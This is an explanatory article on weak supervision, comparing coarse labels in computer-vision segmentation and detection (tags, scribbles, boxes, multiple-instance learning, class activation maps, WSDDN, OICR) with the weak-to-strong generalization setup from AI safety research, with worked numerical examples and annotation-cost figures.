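# Weakly supervised learning in computer vision and weak-to-strong generalization: telling them apart and choosing methods

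## Two meanings of weak supervision

Weak supervision means training a machine-learning model on labels that are incomplete or sometimes wrong. In ordinary supervised learning, each training example, such as a photograph, has a label that gives the full correct answer, called the ground truth. Ground truth is often expensive, and for some tasks nobody can produce it reliably, so people train on worse labels and try to compensate for their flaws.

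Two research traditions train models on weak labels and use much the same terms to describe it. In computer vision, a weak label is usually correct but coarse. For example, an annotator notes that a photograph contains a dog, and the model has to learn which pixels the dog occupies. In research on weak-to-strong generalization, a line of AI safety work that began in late 2023, a weak label has the form the task requires but comes from a weak labeler, meaning a person or model less capable at the task than the model being trained.

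### What a vision model has to predict

For a photograph of two dogs on a living-room sofa, image classification produces only a category, such as "dog". In the competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), each photograph has one label out of 1,000 categories. Localization produces the category plus a bounding box, a rectangle around one of the dogs. Detection produces a box around every object that belongs to one of the model's categories, so both dogs and the sofa. A picture may contain no such object, and false detections lower the score. *OverFeat* (2013), an early paper on using one neural network for all three tasks, ranks them in that order of difficulty, with each task being part of the next.

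Segmentation replaces the rectangles with a label for every pixel, and the resulting outline is called a mask. *A Survey on Label-efficient Deep Image Segmentation* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2022) defines several versions of the task. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel a class, so the two dogs merge into a single "dog" region. Instance segmentation keeps the dogs separate. Panoptic segmentation combines both and also covers what the field calls "stuff", such as wall, floor and sky.

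Semantic segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number in either, and mIoU is the average over the classes. Suppose the living-room photograph has 100 pixels and the only classes are dog and background. The dogs cover 20 pixels. The model marks 25 pixels as dog, and 15 of those are right.

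- Dog: 15 shared pixels, 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 in the union, so 0.50.
- Background: 70 shared pixels, 80 + 75 − 70 = 85 in the union, so 0.82.
- mIoU: (0.50 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.66.

The same prediction has a pixel accuracy of 85%, which looks much better than its mIoU. A useless model that marks everything as background shows more clearly why mIoU is preferable, since its accuracy is 80% but its mIoU is 0.40. Benchmarks add up the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing. PASCAL VOC 2012, a benchmark of everyday photographs on which much of this literature reports results, has 21 classes (20 kinds of object and the background). Papers usually give mIoU as a percentage, so 0.66 becomes 66. Instance and panoptic segmentation use different scores (average precision and panoptic quality), which are not comparable with mIoU.

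### What a pixel label costs

Masks are slow to draw. In *What's the Point*, Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015) estimated the annotation time per PASCAL VOC image for several kinds of label, using published timings and their own timings of crowd workers. They gave no figure for boxes, but *Budget-aware Semi-Supervised Semantic and Instance Segmentation* (2019) gives one, calculated the same way.

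| Label | What the annotator does | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Image tag | Checks 20 classes, 1 s each | 20.0 |
| Point | Clicks once on each class present, 2.4 s each | 22.1 |
| Scribble | Draws one stroke on each class present, 10.9 s each | 34.9 |
| Box | Draws a box around each object, 7 s each | 38.1 |
| Full mask | Outlines each object, 79 s each | 239.7 |

The average image contains 1.5 of the 20 classes and 2.8 objects. Every row therefore includes 18.5 seconds for ruling out the absent classes, so a point takes barely more time than a tag. The figure of 79 seconds per outline comes from *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which reports that workers on another large image collection needed over 22 hours per 1,000 outlines.

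These figures are rough. *ScribbleSup* (2016), an early paper on training from scribbles, reports 25 seconds per image for the same 20 categories, compared with 34.9 in the table, and 50 seconds for 59 categories. The gap between quick and slow labels also depends heavily on how crowded the image is. For Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (Das, Kukleva and colleagues, 2026) gives about 90 minutes per image for a fine mask, 7 minutes for a coarse hand-drawn mask, an estimated 2.2 minutes for scribbles and 45 seconds for points. A full mask takes about 11 times as long as points on PASCAL VOC and 120 times as long on Cityscapes.

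Whether weak labels work better than full masks depends on how much annotation time is available. In 60 hours, Bearman and colleagues could tag all 10,582 training images but draw full masks on only 883. The model trained on those masks reached 22.1 mIoU, against 29.8 for tags, 40.2 for scribbles and 42.9 for points, all within the same 60 hours. With no time limit, full masks on every image reached 58.3 and points reached 42.7. These results come from 2015 networks, and modern ones may learn more from a few hundred masks, but Das and colleagues found the same pattern on Cityscapes, where scribbles beat fine masks by 18.5% with 109 hours of annotation. Their method uses the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on a large stock of masks, so it still depends on earlier mask annotation.

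Better tools have narrowed the gap too. In *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026), annotators who corrected a model's draft mask instead of starting from scratch saved 78% of their time on average. They saved 73% even on a type of image where the drafts were poor, with a mean IoU of about 32%. If the 78% carried over to PASCAL VOC, which is far from certain because the study used industrial images, the outlining part of a full mask would fall from 221 seconds to about 49. The whole label would then take a little over a minute, still nearly twice as long as labeling with boxes.

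### Zhou's three kinds of weak supervision

Most papers take their vocabulary for imperfect labels from Zhi-Hua Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*. Zhou treats weakly supervised learning as an umbrella term and divides it into types according to what is wrong with the labels.

Incomplete supervision means that only some of the training examples have labels. Millions of images are easy to collect from the internet, but people have time to annotate only a small share of them. The model learns from the labeled examples and from whatever it can infer from how the unlabeled ones are distributed.

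Inexact supervision means that the labels are coarser than the required output. Zhou's example is an image-level label where one would like a label for every object. For segmentation, Shen and colleagues explain that a tag guarantees that at least one pixel in the image belongs to the class, a box guarantees at least one such pixel inside the rectangle, and a scribble gives the class of only the pixels it covers. In the living-room photograph, the tag "dog" is compatible with a dog of any size in any position.

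In inaccurate supervision, the labels have the required form but some of them are wrong. Zhou attributes the errors to careless or weary annotators and to images that are hard to categorize. He also discusses crowdsourcing, where some workers assign labels almost at random and some tasks are too difficult for many workers. The usual remedies are to take a majority vote over several workers, or to find examples whose labels disagree with those of their neighbors and remove or relabel them. Both work best when the errors are scattered, and most of the theory Zhou reviews assumes that errors are random.

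Zhou adds that the three kinds often occur together in practice, as they do in the point-label experiment. When Bearman and colleagues checked their workers' clicks against the PASCAL VOC masks, 7.2% of the points fell on a pixel of a different class. The share rose to 14.8% when they asked for a click on every object instead of one per class, partly because workers clicked on blurry or tiny objects that the ground truth leaves out. So "correct but coarse" labels are correct most of the time, and how often depends on what annotators are asked to do. Bearman and colleagues also trained a model on 100 images with full masks and 10,482 with only points. It reached 53.1 mIoU with an average of 24.5 seconds of annotation per image, not far below the 58.3 reached with full masks. That training set is incomplete because few images have masks, inexact because the rest have only points, and somewhat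 inaccurate because some points are misplaced.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

All of this assumes that somebody could supply the right label, given enough time. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Ansh observes that supervised learning depends heavily on the labeler being more capable than the model, and that we should not expect it to always work when the model is the more capable one.

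AI safety researchers worry about the reversed order because of how developers train today's assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether the code is safe or does what the user wanted.

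Nobody can run that experiment yet in the form that matters, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI built an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model for the system more capable than its supervisor. OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, asks whether small models can supervise large ones. The procedure has three steps, and each yields a score on the same test.

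1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, and have it label examples that it did not train on. This model is the teacher, and its own accuracy is the teacher score.
2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. This is the student, and its accuracy against ground truth is the student score.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on ground truth instead. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do if its labels were right.

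Weak-to-strong generalization is the name for what happens when the student beats the teacher. To express how much of the available ground the student made up, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{teacher score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{teacher score}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on ground truth. All three scores in the formula require ground truth, which is available in experiments on known tasks but would be missing for a system whose work humans cannot evaluate.

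A student may outperform the teacher whose labels it learns from because it is already pretrained. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal grasp of whether code does what the user asked for. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which of the things the student already knows is wanted. Without this prior knowledge, a large enough student with enough data should learn to copy the teacher, errors included, and end up with a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues tested whether students outperform their teachers, using models from the GPT-4 family on language benchmarks, chess puzzles and predicting human preferences between chatbot answers. The student beat the teacher in nearly every setting, though by widely varying amounts.

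"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons its experiments may make the method look more effective than it would be when humans supervise superhuman models. First, future models will probably represent human behavior very well, so human mistakes would be easy for them to imitate, whereas a large language model may have no ready-made representation of a small model's mistakes. Second, the student's pretraining data consists largely of text by people who are competent at these tasks, so it has already seen performance at the level the experiment tries to draw out. A superhuman model would not have seen such examples.

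Burns and colleagues call their problem "a special type of weakly supervised learning", meaning training on unreliable labels. In Zhou's terms, that covers only inaccurate supervision, so it leaves out much of what vision researchers mean by the term, such as training on image tags. The labels in Burns and colleagues' problem are also a difficult case of inaccurate supervision, because a small model makes systematic errors on the examples that are hard for it. These errors depend on the input and do not average out as random ones do.

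The labels in the two traditions are weak for different reasons. An annotator who tags the living-room photograph "dog" could have outlined both dogs, but used a tag because outlining takes over a minute per dog. The tag is correct but doesn't show where the dogs are. In weak-to-strong generalization, the weak labeler gives a complete answer, which may be wrong because the labeler isn't capable of a better one. More annotation time would let the annotator replace the tag with a mask, but it would do little to correct the weak labeler's mistakes.

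## Deciding which kind of weak label you have

The kind of supervision a label gives depends on who made it, under what conditions and for which task, so the name of the label type does not settle it. For example, two annotators can both draw a box around a cat, but a box with a wide margin gives less information about which pixels are cat than a snug one. Five questions about a sample of the actual labels will classify most cases.

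1. Does the label have the form of the required output?
2. Is it true, as far as it goes?
3. Could its author have given the full correct label with more time or pay?
4. Is the student more capable than the author, and in what sense?
5. Is any ground truth available?

The kind of weak label you have depends on the task. The same image tags, such as "dog", give full supervision for image classification but inexact supervision for segmentation, because they don't show which pixels belong to the object.

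Whether a label is true is separate from how detailed it is. For the living-room photograph, "dog" is true and "cat" is false, though both are equally coarse. Spotting a false label doesn't always require knowing the full correct one. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that anyone can see "strawberry" is wrong for a photograph of a tree without knowing the species. Agreement between annotators doesn't prove that a label is true, because they may all have misread the instructions in the same way. The paper draws on 132 publications and ten interviews to identify five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These look alike in the finished labels but need different fixes. For a task such as judging a speaker's intent, there may be no single true answer to compare the label with.

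You can distinguish annotators who took a shortcut from weak labelers by asking whether more time and pay would have improved the labels. A person who drew a box could have drawn the mask, but a small image classifier gives the same answer when run again.

Capability can mean size, pretraining or score on the task, and these can rank two models differently. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for students built on DINO, a family of networks that learn from images without any labels. One student, which used a ResNet-50 network, had better pretraining than AlexNet but fewer than half as many parameters. It reached 63.7% accuracy when trained on ground truth and 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels, against 56.6% for AlexNet itself. A labeler counts as weak if its score on the task is below the student's strong ceiling,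 which is the score the student reaches when trained on ground truth. The comparison uses the ceiling because a student that hasn't trained yet has no score. If nobody can measure the ceiling, size and pretraining are only hints. The people who provide tags, scribbles and boxes are usually more capable than the student, because a person can outline a dog better than the student can.

Checking 200 randomly chosen labels against ground truth is enough to estimate an error rate of around 10% to within about 4 percentage points. A small number of ground-truth labels can also make training possible. In *Learning from Indirect Observations* (2019), a classifier could not learn fine categories from coarse ones such as "large vehicle" alone, but adding a few fine labels brought its accuracy close to that from adding many. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and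 colleagues, 2020) calls training on a trusted set alongside an untrusted one "biquality learning".

### The formal difference

Let x be the input, such as an image, and y its true label in the full form, such as a mask. A correct coarse label is a function of the true label:

$$s = g(y)$$

Here g is a rule that discards detail. For the image tag "cat", each pixel counts as 1 if it shows a cat and 0 if not, and g takes the maximum over all pixels. *The Weak Supervision Landscape* (Poyiadzi, Bacaicoa-Barber et al., 2022) uses the same notation for any label attached to a group of examples. Taking the maximum gives multiple-instance learning (MIL), where the label records only whether the group contains at least one positive example. Counting the examples of each class instead gives learning from label proportions.

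Many different masks can lead to the same s. Together they form the set of labels consistent with it,

$$C(s) = \{\,y' : g(y') = s\,\}$$

and the true label y is always one of them. A weak labeler's output is different:

$$\tilde{y} = f(x)$$

The weak label f(x) has the same form as the true label y, but the labeler computes it from the input x alone. It may differ from y, and whether it does depends on x.

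Human annotators also work from the image alone. We can write their tags as g(y) only because people recognize cats reliably, an assumption worth checking. Scribbles also depend on where the annotator chose to draw, but as long as the marked pixels are labeled correctly, the true mask is still among the masks consistent with the scribble.

If each pixel in a 2-by-2-pixel image is either cat or background, there are 16 possible masks, few enough to list. Suppose the bottom-right pixel of the true mask is background and the other three are cat.

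| Label | Masks that fit, out of 16 | Is the true mask among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Tag "cat" | 15 | Yes |
| Tight box around the whole image | 7 | Yes |
| Scribble on one cat pixel and one background pixel | 4 | Yes |
| Mask from a weak model | 1 | Only if all four pixels are right |

The tag rules out only the mask with no cat pixels. A tight box touches the object on all four sides, so each row and each column must contain a cat pixel. That holds for the full mask, the four masks with three cat pixels and the two diagonal ones. The scribble fixes two pixels and leaves the other two free.

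Now suppose the weak model marks all four pixels as cat and gets three right. Its label fits only one mask, which makes it the most specific in the table, but it is also the only one that rules out the correct mask.

Correct coarse labels can be combined without ruling out the correct answer, because each label allows it. For example, the tight box and a scribble that marks the top-left pixel as cat and the bottom-right as background together leave only the true mask. Combining the masks of two weak models offers no such guarantee, since the second may repeat the first one's mistake. To correct a weak model's error, the student has to predict something different from its label.

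Having the true label in the set is not enough to find it, however. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition under which coarse labels are sufficient. Roughly, any two different distributions of true labels must produce noticeably different distributions of coarse labels. Essentially any problem that an algorithm working from averages over the data can learn efficiently from full labels is then also efficiently learnable from coarse ones. Such algorithms include gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks.

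Tags fail this condition in the 2-by-2 example because a collection in which cats always fill the image gets the same tags as one in which they always leave a corner free. A model trained on tags therefore needs another source of information about where objects end. Shen and colleagues list several assumptions that segmentation methods use for this, such as that pixels with similar color and texture probably belong to the same region.

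### Random errors and errors that depend on the input

When labels have the required form but some are wrong, it matters a great deal what the errors depend on. The usual description is a matrix of probabilities:

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i,\, x)$$

Label errors can be described by the probability that example x, whose true class is i, gets the label j. In the simplest case, every example has the same error rate ε and the errors are spread evenly, so each of the K − 1 wrong classes has probability ε/(K − 1). If the errors are class-dependent, trucks may be labeled as cars more often than frogs are labeled as birds, but every truck is equally likely to be mislabeled. If they are input-dependent, a blurry truck may be more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. A weak model that always gives the same answer to the same input is an extreme case of input-dependent error, because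 x alone determines the label.

Human errors also depend on the input. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Three workers labeled each image, and the three sets of labels were wrong on 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% of images. If those errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, all three workers would have given the same wrong label to about 3 images, but the published rates imply that this happened to about 240. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote would have left about 6% of the labels wrong, but it actually left 9%.

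Some of this excess comes from classes that are easy to confuse, since workers mixed up trucks and automobiles 25–30% of the time. But Wei and colleagues tested whether the class alone could account for the errors and found that it could not. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) measures this with a score that is zero when all examples of a class have the same error probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge.

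Burns and colleagues used a set of science questions to test how random and input-dependent errors affect a student. Their teacher was a simple classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy it exactly, and the student ended up not much better than the teacher. They then flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy matched the teacher's. A student trained on these labels was substantially more accurate than the labels. In a further test, they kept the error rate fixed but chose which labels to flip in several ways, such as flipping those of the longest questions, and the results varied widely.

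This is why the theoretical model in Wu and Sahai (2025), *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, requires that the student can represent everything the teacher does, including its errors. They note that without this condition, the weak labels could just be correct labels with independent noise, which is intuitively a much simpler problem.

### Six common sources

In this table, the first three sources supply labels for a segmentation model and the last three for a classifier.

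| Source | Required form? | True? | Full label with more time or pay? | Student more capable than author? | Where ground truth could come from | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tags | No | Mostly | Yes | Usually not | The same people, drawing masks | Inexact |
| Scribbles | No | Mostly | Yes | Usually not | The same people, drawing masks | Inexact |
| Loose boxes | No | Depends on the interpretation | Yes | Usually not | The same people, drawing masks | Inexact, and also inaccurate if treated as tight |
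| Tired annotator | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Usually not | The same person after a rest | Inaccurate, errors close to random |
| Non-expert annotator | Yes | Often not on hard cases | No | Sometimes | An expert | Inaccurate, input-dependent; a weak labeler if the student is more capable |
| Small classifier | Yes | Often not on hard cases | No | Yes, if its ceiling is higher | People, on tasks they can judge | Weak labeler if the student is more capable |

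If a bounding box is loose, everything outside it is still background, but some rows and columns inside it may contain no pixels of the object. In a tight box, every row and column contains at least one. *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2020) trains networks with both properties as constraints, so a loose box makes some of the tightness constraints false. *LooseCut* (2015) measures looseness as the percentage of extra area, so enlarging a tight 100-by-100-pixel box to 120 by 120 makes it 44% loose. Of the 240 rows and columns in the new box, 40 contain no part of the object, so one in six of the tightness constraints is false.

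The same thing can happen in the 2-by-2 image. Suppose the cat fills only the left column, but the annotator draws the box around the whole image. If we assume the box is tight, seven masks fit and none of them is the true one. If we assume only that the box contains at least one cat pixel, 15 masks fit, including the true one, but the box is then no more informative than a tag.

A tired annotator and a non-expert can produce the same wrong label for different reasons. In *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2020) studied people who sorted social media posts during disasters. They use a distinction from psychology between slips, where the annotator knows the category but loses attention, and mistakes, where the annotator hasn't fully learned the category. More training is unlikely to reduce slips,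 but a better order of items or a lighter workload may. Annotators who make mistakes need more examples of the category.

Slips aren't perfectly random, because annotators tend to repeat a category they have just used several times. Shuffling the items should at least keep these repeats from correlating with the content. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) treats momentary inattention and fatigue as sources of unsystematic noise. An inexpensive way to tell a tired annotator from a non-expert is to have each redo a sample after a break. The tired annotator should correct many of the errors, while the non-expert should repeat most of them.

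The small classifier counts as a weak labeler here because it labels every example, including those it can't handle. If it labeled only the easy examples, all correctly, and skipped the rest, the supervision would be incomplete instead. Burns and colleagues call learning from such labels easy-to-hard generalization. Wu and Sahai consider the teacher's errors in weak-to-strong generalization the most important difference between the two problems.

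### Mixed cases

The categories combine in practice, as Zhou warned. Wei and colleagues also collected labels for CIFAR-100, whose 100 fine classes fall into 20 broad groups. Workers chose a group and then a class within it. The fine labels were wrong 40.2% of the time and the broad ones 25.6%. Training on only the broad labels would avoid more than a third of the errors, but those labels are both inexact, because each covers several classes, and inaccurate, because about a quarter of them are wrong.

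A label can also be coarse because the annotator lacks the expertise to give a finer one. In an example from Fotakis and colleagues, a dog expert and a cat expert label the same photographs. The dog expert gives the breed of every dog but writes only "cat" for a Persian cat. This is ordinary inexact supervision, because the label is true and the correct breed is among those that fit it. The question about time and pay would wrongly suggest a weak labeler here, since this annotator could not name the breed for any amount of extra pay. If the dog expert had guessed a breed, the supervision would have been inaccurate instead.

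Crowd workers can be weak labelers too. Individual workers in the CIFAR-10 study were right about 82% of the time, while networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels get well over 95% of test images right, so the student is more capable on this task. Some of the workers' errors were probably slips that a second look would fix, but some vehicles may be unrecognizable to anyone in images this small.

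The most common mixture arises when a model turns tags or boxes into masks that are then used as training labels. These pseudo-masks have the required form and their errors depend on the input, so they behave like a weak labeler's output. Unlike most weak labelers' output, they come with a coarse label that is probably correct and can be used to reject some bad masks. In the 2-by-2 image, the tight box rules out 9 of the 16 possible masks, but it can't rule out a wrong mask that marks all four pixels as cat, because that mask fits the box.

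### What goes wrong when a source is in the wrong class

Treating a coarse label as a complete one adds errors that the annotator never made. Filling a box with "cat" mislabels the background in its corners, and assuming that every pixel outside a scribble is background mislabels most of the cat. In the 2-by-2 image, the filled box gets one pixel wrong and the scribble gets two wrong. Both errors follow the shape of the object, so they depend on the input and the student can learn them. *Prompt learning with bounding box constraints for medical image segmentation* (2025) describes this as a well-known problem with methods that use boxes as initial pseudo-labels, where errors in the first segmentation spread through later rounds of training. Constraints on tightness and size don't assign a label to each pixel, but they are only as accurate as the boxes. *Medical image segmentation with imperfect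 3D bounding boxes* (2021) instead trains a model on a small set of accurately labeled data to correct the boxes first.

The opposite mistake is to treat a weak labeler's output as a constraint that the truth must satisfy. If the output is a mask, the only prediction that fully satisfies the constraint is that same mask, so a student that does so has copied its teacher. Methods designed for tags and boxes often penalize any prediction that contradicts the label, which is sensible if the label is correct. With a weak teacher, the same penalty applies when the student is right and the teacher is wrong.

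Mistaking input-dependent errors for random ones makes the labels look easier to repair than they are. A team that has three crowd workers label each image might expect a majority vote to leave 6% errors and get 9%. Adding more labels from the same weak model helps even less, because the model makes the same errors on the same kinds of example. Many methods for noisy labels come from work on artificial random or class-dependent noise, and Wei and colleagues found consistent gaps between these methods' performance on artificial noise and on human errors. In research on weak-to-strong generalization, replacing the weak model's errors with random label flips at the same rate will probably make it look much easier for a student to outperform its teacher.

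## Learning object locations from image tags

Most methods that locate objects using only image tags are a form of multiple-instance learning (MIL), in which one label, such as "dog", applies to a whole group of items, such as the pixels of a photograph.

### From drug molecules to photographs

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) named the multiple instance problem in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, while trying to predict which molecules would make good drugs. Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a larger molecule. But a drug molecule changes shape as its bonds rotate, and one with five rotating bonds can settle into roughly 3⁵ = 243 shapes, though many are too unlikely to matter. A laboratory can measure whether the molecule binds, but not which shape binds.

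They compare this to a locksmith's problem. Each member of an office's staff has a key to the supply room somewhere on their key chain. The locksmith must work out the shape of that key from the chains, without trying any key in the door. Chains from people who work elsewhere are also useful, because none of their keys opens the door.

In MIL terms, a key chain is a bag and each key is an instance. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. The bag's label is therefore the maximum of its instances' labels, just as an image's tag is the maximum of its pixels' labels.

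A negative label means that every instance in the bag is negative, while a positive label guarantees only that at least one instance is positive.

Dietterich and colleagues tested their algorithms on two sets of molecules, one of 92 and one of 102, that people had labeled as musky or not. They described each shape a molecule could take by 166 measurements. Their best algorithm looked for ranges of the relevant measurements such that every musky molecule had at least one shape within all the ranges and no other molecule did. It predicted 89% of the molecules correctly, while algorithms that ignored the uncertainty about which shape caused the smell did very poorly.

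In the same year, Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) applied MIL to photographs to learn a simple description of a person, treating each image as a bag. As Zhi-Hua Zhou points out in his survey, a molecule comes with its shapes, but somebody has to decide what the instances of an image are. Early work cut images into patches. Detection methods typically use an algorithm such as Selective Search, which proposes about 2,000 boxes per photograph that might contain an object. The tag "dog" then means that at least one of these boxes contains a dog.

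### Combining region scores

A network can give each region a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show a dog, but training only has one tag to compare these scores with. Pooling combines the region scores into a score for the image. The most direct choice is the maximum, which copies the standard assumption. Another is noisy-or, which treats the regions as independent chances of finding a dog and calculates the probability that at least one succeeds:

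$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

Suppose a photograph has three regions, showing a dog's head, back and tail, with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Noisy-or gives an image score of 1 − (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.928. Training on the tag raises each region's score in proportion to the derivative of the image score with respect to that region's score. For the head under noisy-or, this derivative is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

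| Pooling | Image score | Head (0.9) | Back (0.2) | Tail (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.900 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy-or | 0.928 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The head gets all of the training signal under the maximum and 81% of it under noisy-or. In the second case, the imbalance grows during training. Once the head's score reaches 0.99, the derivative for the back drops to 0.009 and the head's share rises to 98%. A model that reliably recognizes dogs' heads therefore gets almost no training signal for learning what a dog's back looks like. The best-known weakness of learning from tags is that the model finds the most recognizable part of an object instead of the whole.

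Average pooling spreads the signal evenly over the whole image, including background such as the sofa behind a dog. Chen and Sun (2023), in *Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Image-Level Labels*, explain that this pushes every pixel in the same direction, which makes objects harder to tell from their background. Some methods compromise with log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum that gives lower-scoring regions a larger share of the signal than the maximum does.

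### Class activation maps

A class activation map (CAM) is a heat map of the image regions that drove a classifier's decision for a class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed how to get one from an ordinary image classifier. (Their lead author is Bolei Zhou, not the Zhi-Hua Zhou of the survey.)

The last convolutional layer of such a network contains many units, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Unit k produces a grid of values f_k(x, y) that shows how strongly its pattern appears at each position. The network adds up each grid (dividing by the number of positions makes it an average), multiplies each total by a weight w that it has learned for the class, and sums the results to get the class score. Applying the same weights before adding up the positions gives the map:

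$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

For example, suppose the grid has four positions, and a cat fills all of them except the bottom right. One unit responds to ears, with a value of 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Another responds to fur, with a value of 0.5 at the top left, 1 at the top right and bottom left, and 0 at the bottom right. If the weights for "cat" are 3 for ears and 1 for fur, the map is 3.5 at the top left, 1 at the top right and bottom left, and 0 at the bottom right. The class score is the sum of these four values, 5.5.

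We can read this as MIL in which the positions are the instances, the map gives their scores, and summing the scores pools them. The tag constrains only the total, so a map with 5.5 on the ear and 0 everywhere else would fit it as well as the map that covers the cat.

Zhou and colleagues keep the positions whose value is above 20% of the map's maximum and draw a box around the largest connected group. In the example, the cutoff is 0.7, which keeps exactly the three cat positions. A cutoff of 50% of the maximum would keep only the ear. Turning heat maps into masks for segmentation also requires choosing a cutoff, as the next section describes.

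Zhou and colleagues trained on 1.3 million tagged ImageNet photographs and measured localization error, the share of photographs for which none of five guesses had both the right class and a well-placed box. The same network had an error of 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with maximum pooling, although both versions classified about equally well. They argue that averaging rewards the network for finding every recognizable part, whereas the maximum rewards only the best one. Even so, their published maps for a hen and for a briard, a breed of dog, highlight the animal's head.

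On the test set, the average-pooling network's error was 42.9%, and a more elaborate rule for drawing boxes reduced it to 37.1%. A similar network trained with boxes had an error of 26.7%. Zhou and colleagues trained their network on tags alone, but they kept the elaborate rule because it helped on the validation set, which they could measure only with ground-truth boxes. *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (2026), which looks for drones in thermal video, reports separately which labels it used for training, for choosing a version of the model and for calibration. The same information would help anyone comparing "tag-only" methods.

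### From classifier to detector

Detectors also give each box a confidence score, which is used to compute the usual metric, mean average precision (mAP). Average precision for a class is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and gives correct boxes higher confidence than false ones, and mAP is the mean over the classes. On PASCAL VOC, a box is correct if its intersection over union with a true box is more than 0.5.

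Most tag-only detectors descend from the weakly supervised deep detection network, or WSDDN, which Bilen and Vedaldi (2015), in *Weakly Supervised Deep Detection Networks*, built from a pretrained image classifier. WSDDN scores each proposed region in two separate streams. The classification stream compares the classes within one region, so its scores for that region add up to 1 over the classes. The detection stream compares the regions within one class, so its scores for "dog" add up to 1 over the regions. A region's final score is the product of the two, and the image's score for a class is the sum over all regions. Here is how that might look for the class "dog" with three regions:

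| Region | Classification stream | Detection stream | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Whole dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Sofa | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Image score | | | 0.77 |

Because the detection scores add up to 1, the image score is a weighted average of the classification scores and can't exceed the highest of them. Moving all the weight to the head would raise the image score from 0.77 to 0.9. If the tag is "dog", training therefore favors the head over the whole dog, unless the network learns to give whole dogs higher classification scores. Training would also favor the head over a second dog, since moving weight from the head to that dog lowers the image score unless its classification score is at least as high.

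On VOC 2007, WSDDN reached 34.9 mAP with its best single network and 39.3 with three combined, up from a previous best of 31.6. The combined network's average precision was 94.7 for deciding whether a photograph contained a person, but only 10.8 for drawing a box around one. Bilen and Vedaldi found that by far the most important failure was detecting a part of an object, such as a face, instead of the whole. Without corrections, the largest of their three networks scored 24.3 and the smallest 31.1, because the largest could recognize an object from a smaller piece of it. They raised the largest network's score to 34.8 by switching to a proposal method that also rates how likely each box is to enclose an object, and by penalizing differences between the features of the top-scoring region and those of regions that overlap it heavily.

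Tang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Instance Detection Network with Online Instance Classifier Refinement*, added further classifiers to a simplified WSDDN, each of which learns from the one before. Their method, OICR, works as follows:

1. For each class in the image's tags, take the region that the basic network scores highest.
2. Label that region, and every region whose intersection over union with it is above 0.5, as the class. Label the rest as background.
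3. Train a new classifier on these labels, weighting them by the top region's score so that poor choices early in training count for little.
4. Use the new classifier's scores to make labels for the next one, for three rounds in all.

One round of refinement raised mAP on VOC 2007 from 29.5 to 35.6, and three rounds raised it to 37.9. Without the weights in step 3, mAP after three rounds was 32.8. Tang and colleagues then combined two such models and trained a standard detector on the models' top-scoring boxes, treating them as ground truth. This detector reached 47.0. *Weakly supervised object detection using pseudo-strong labels* (2016) had already proposed training a standard detector on WSDDN's output.

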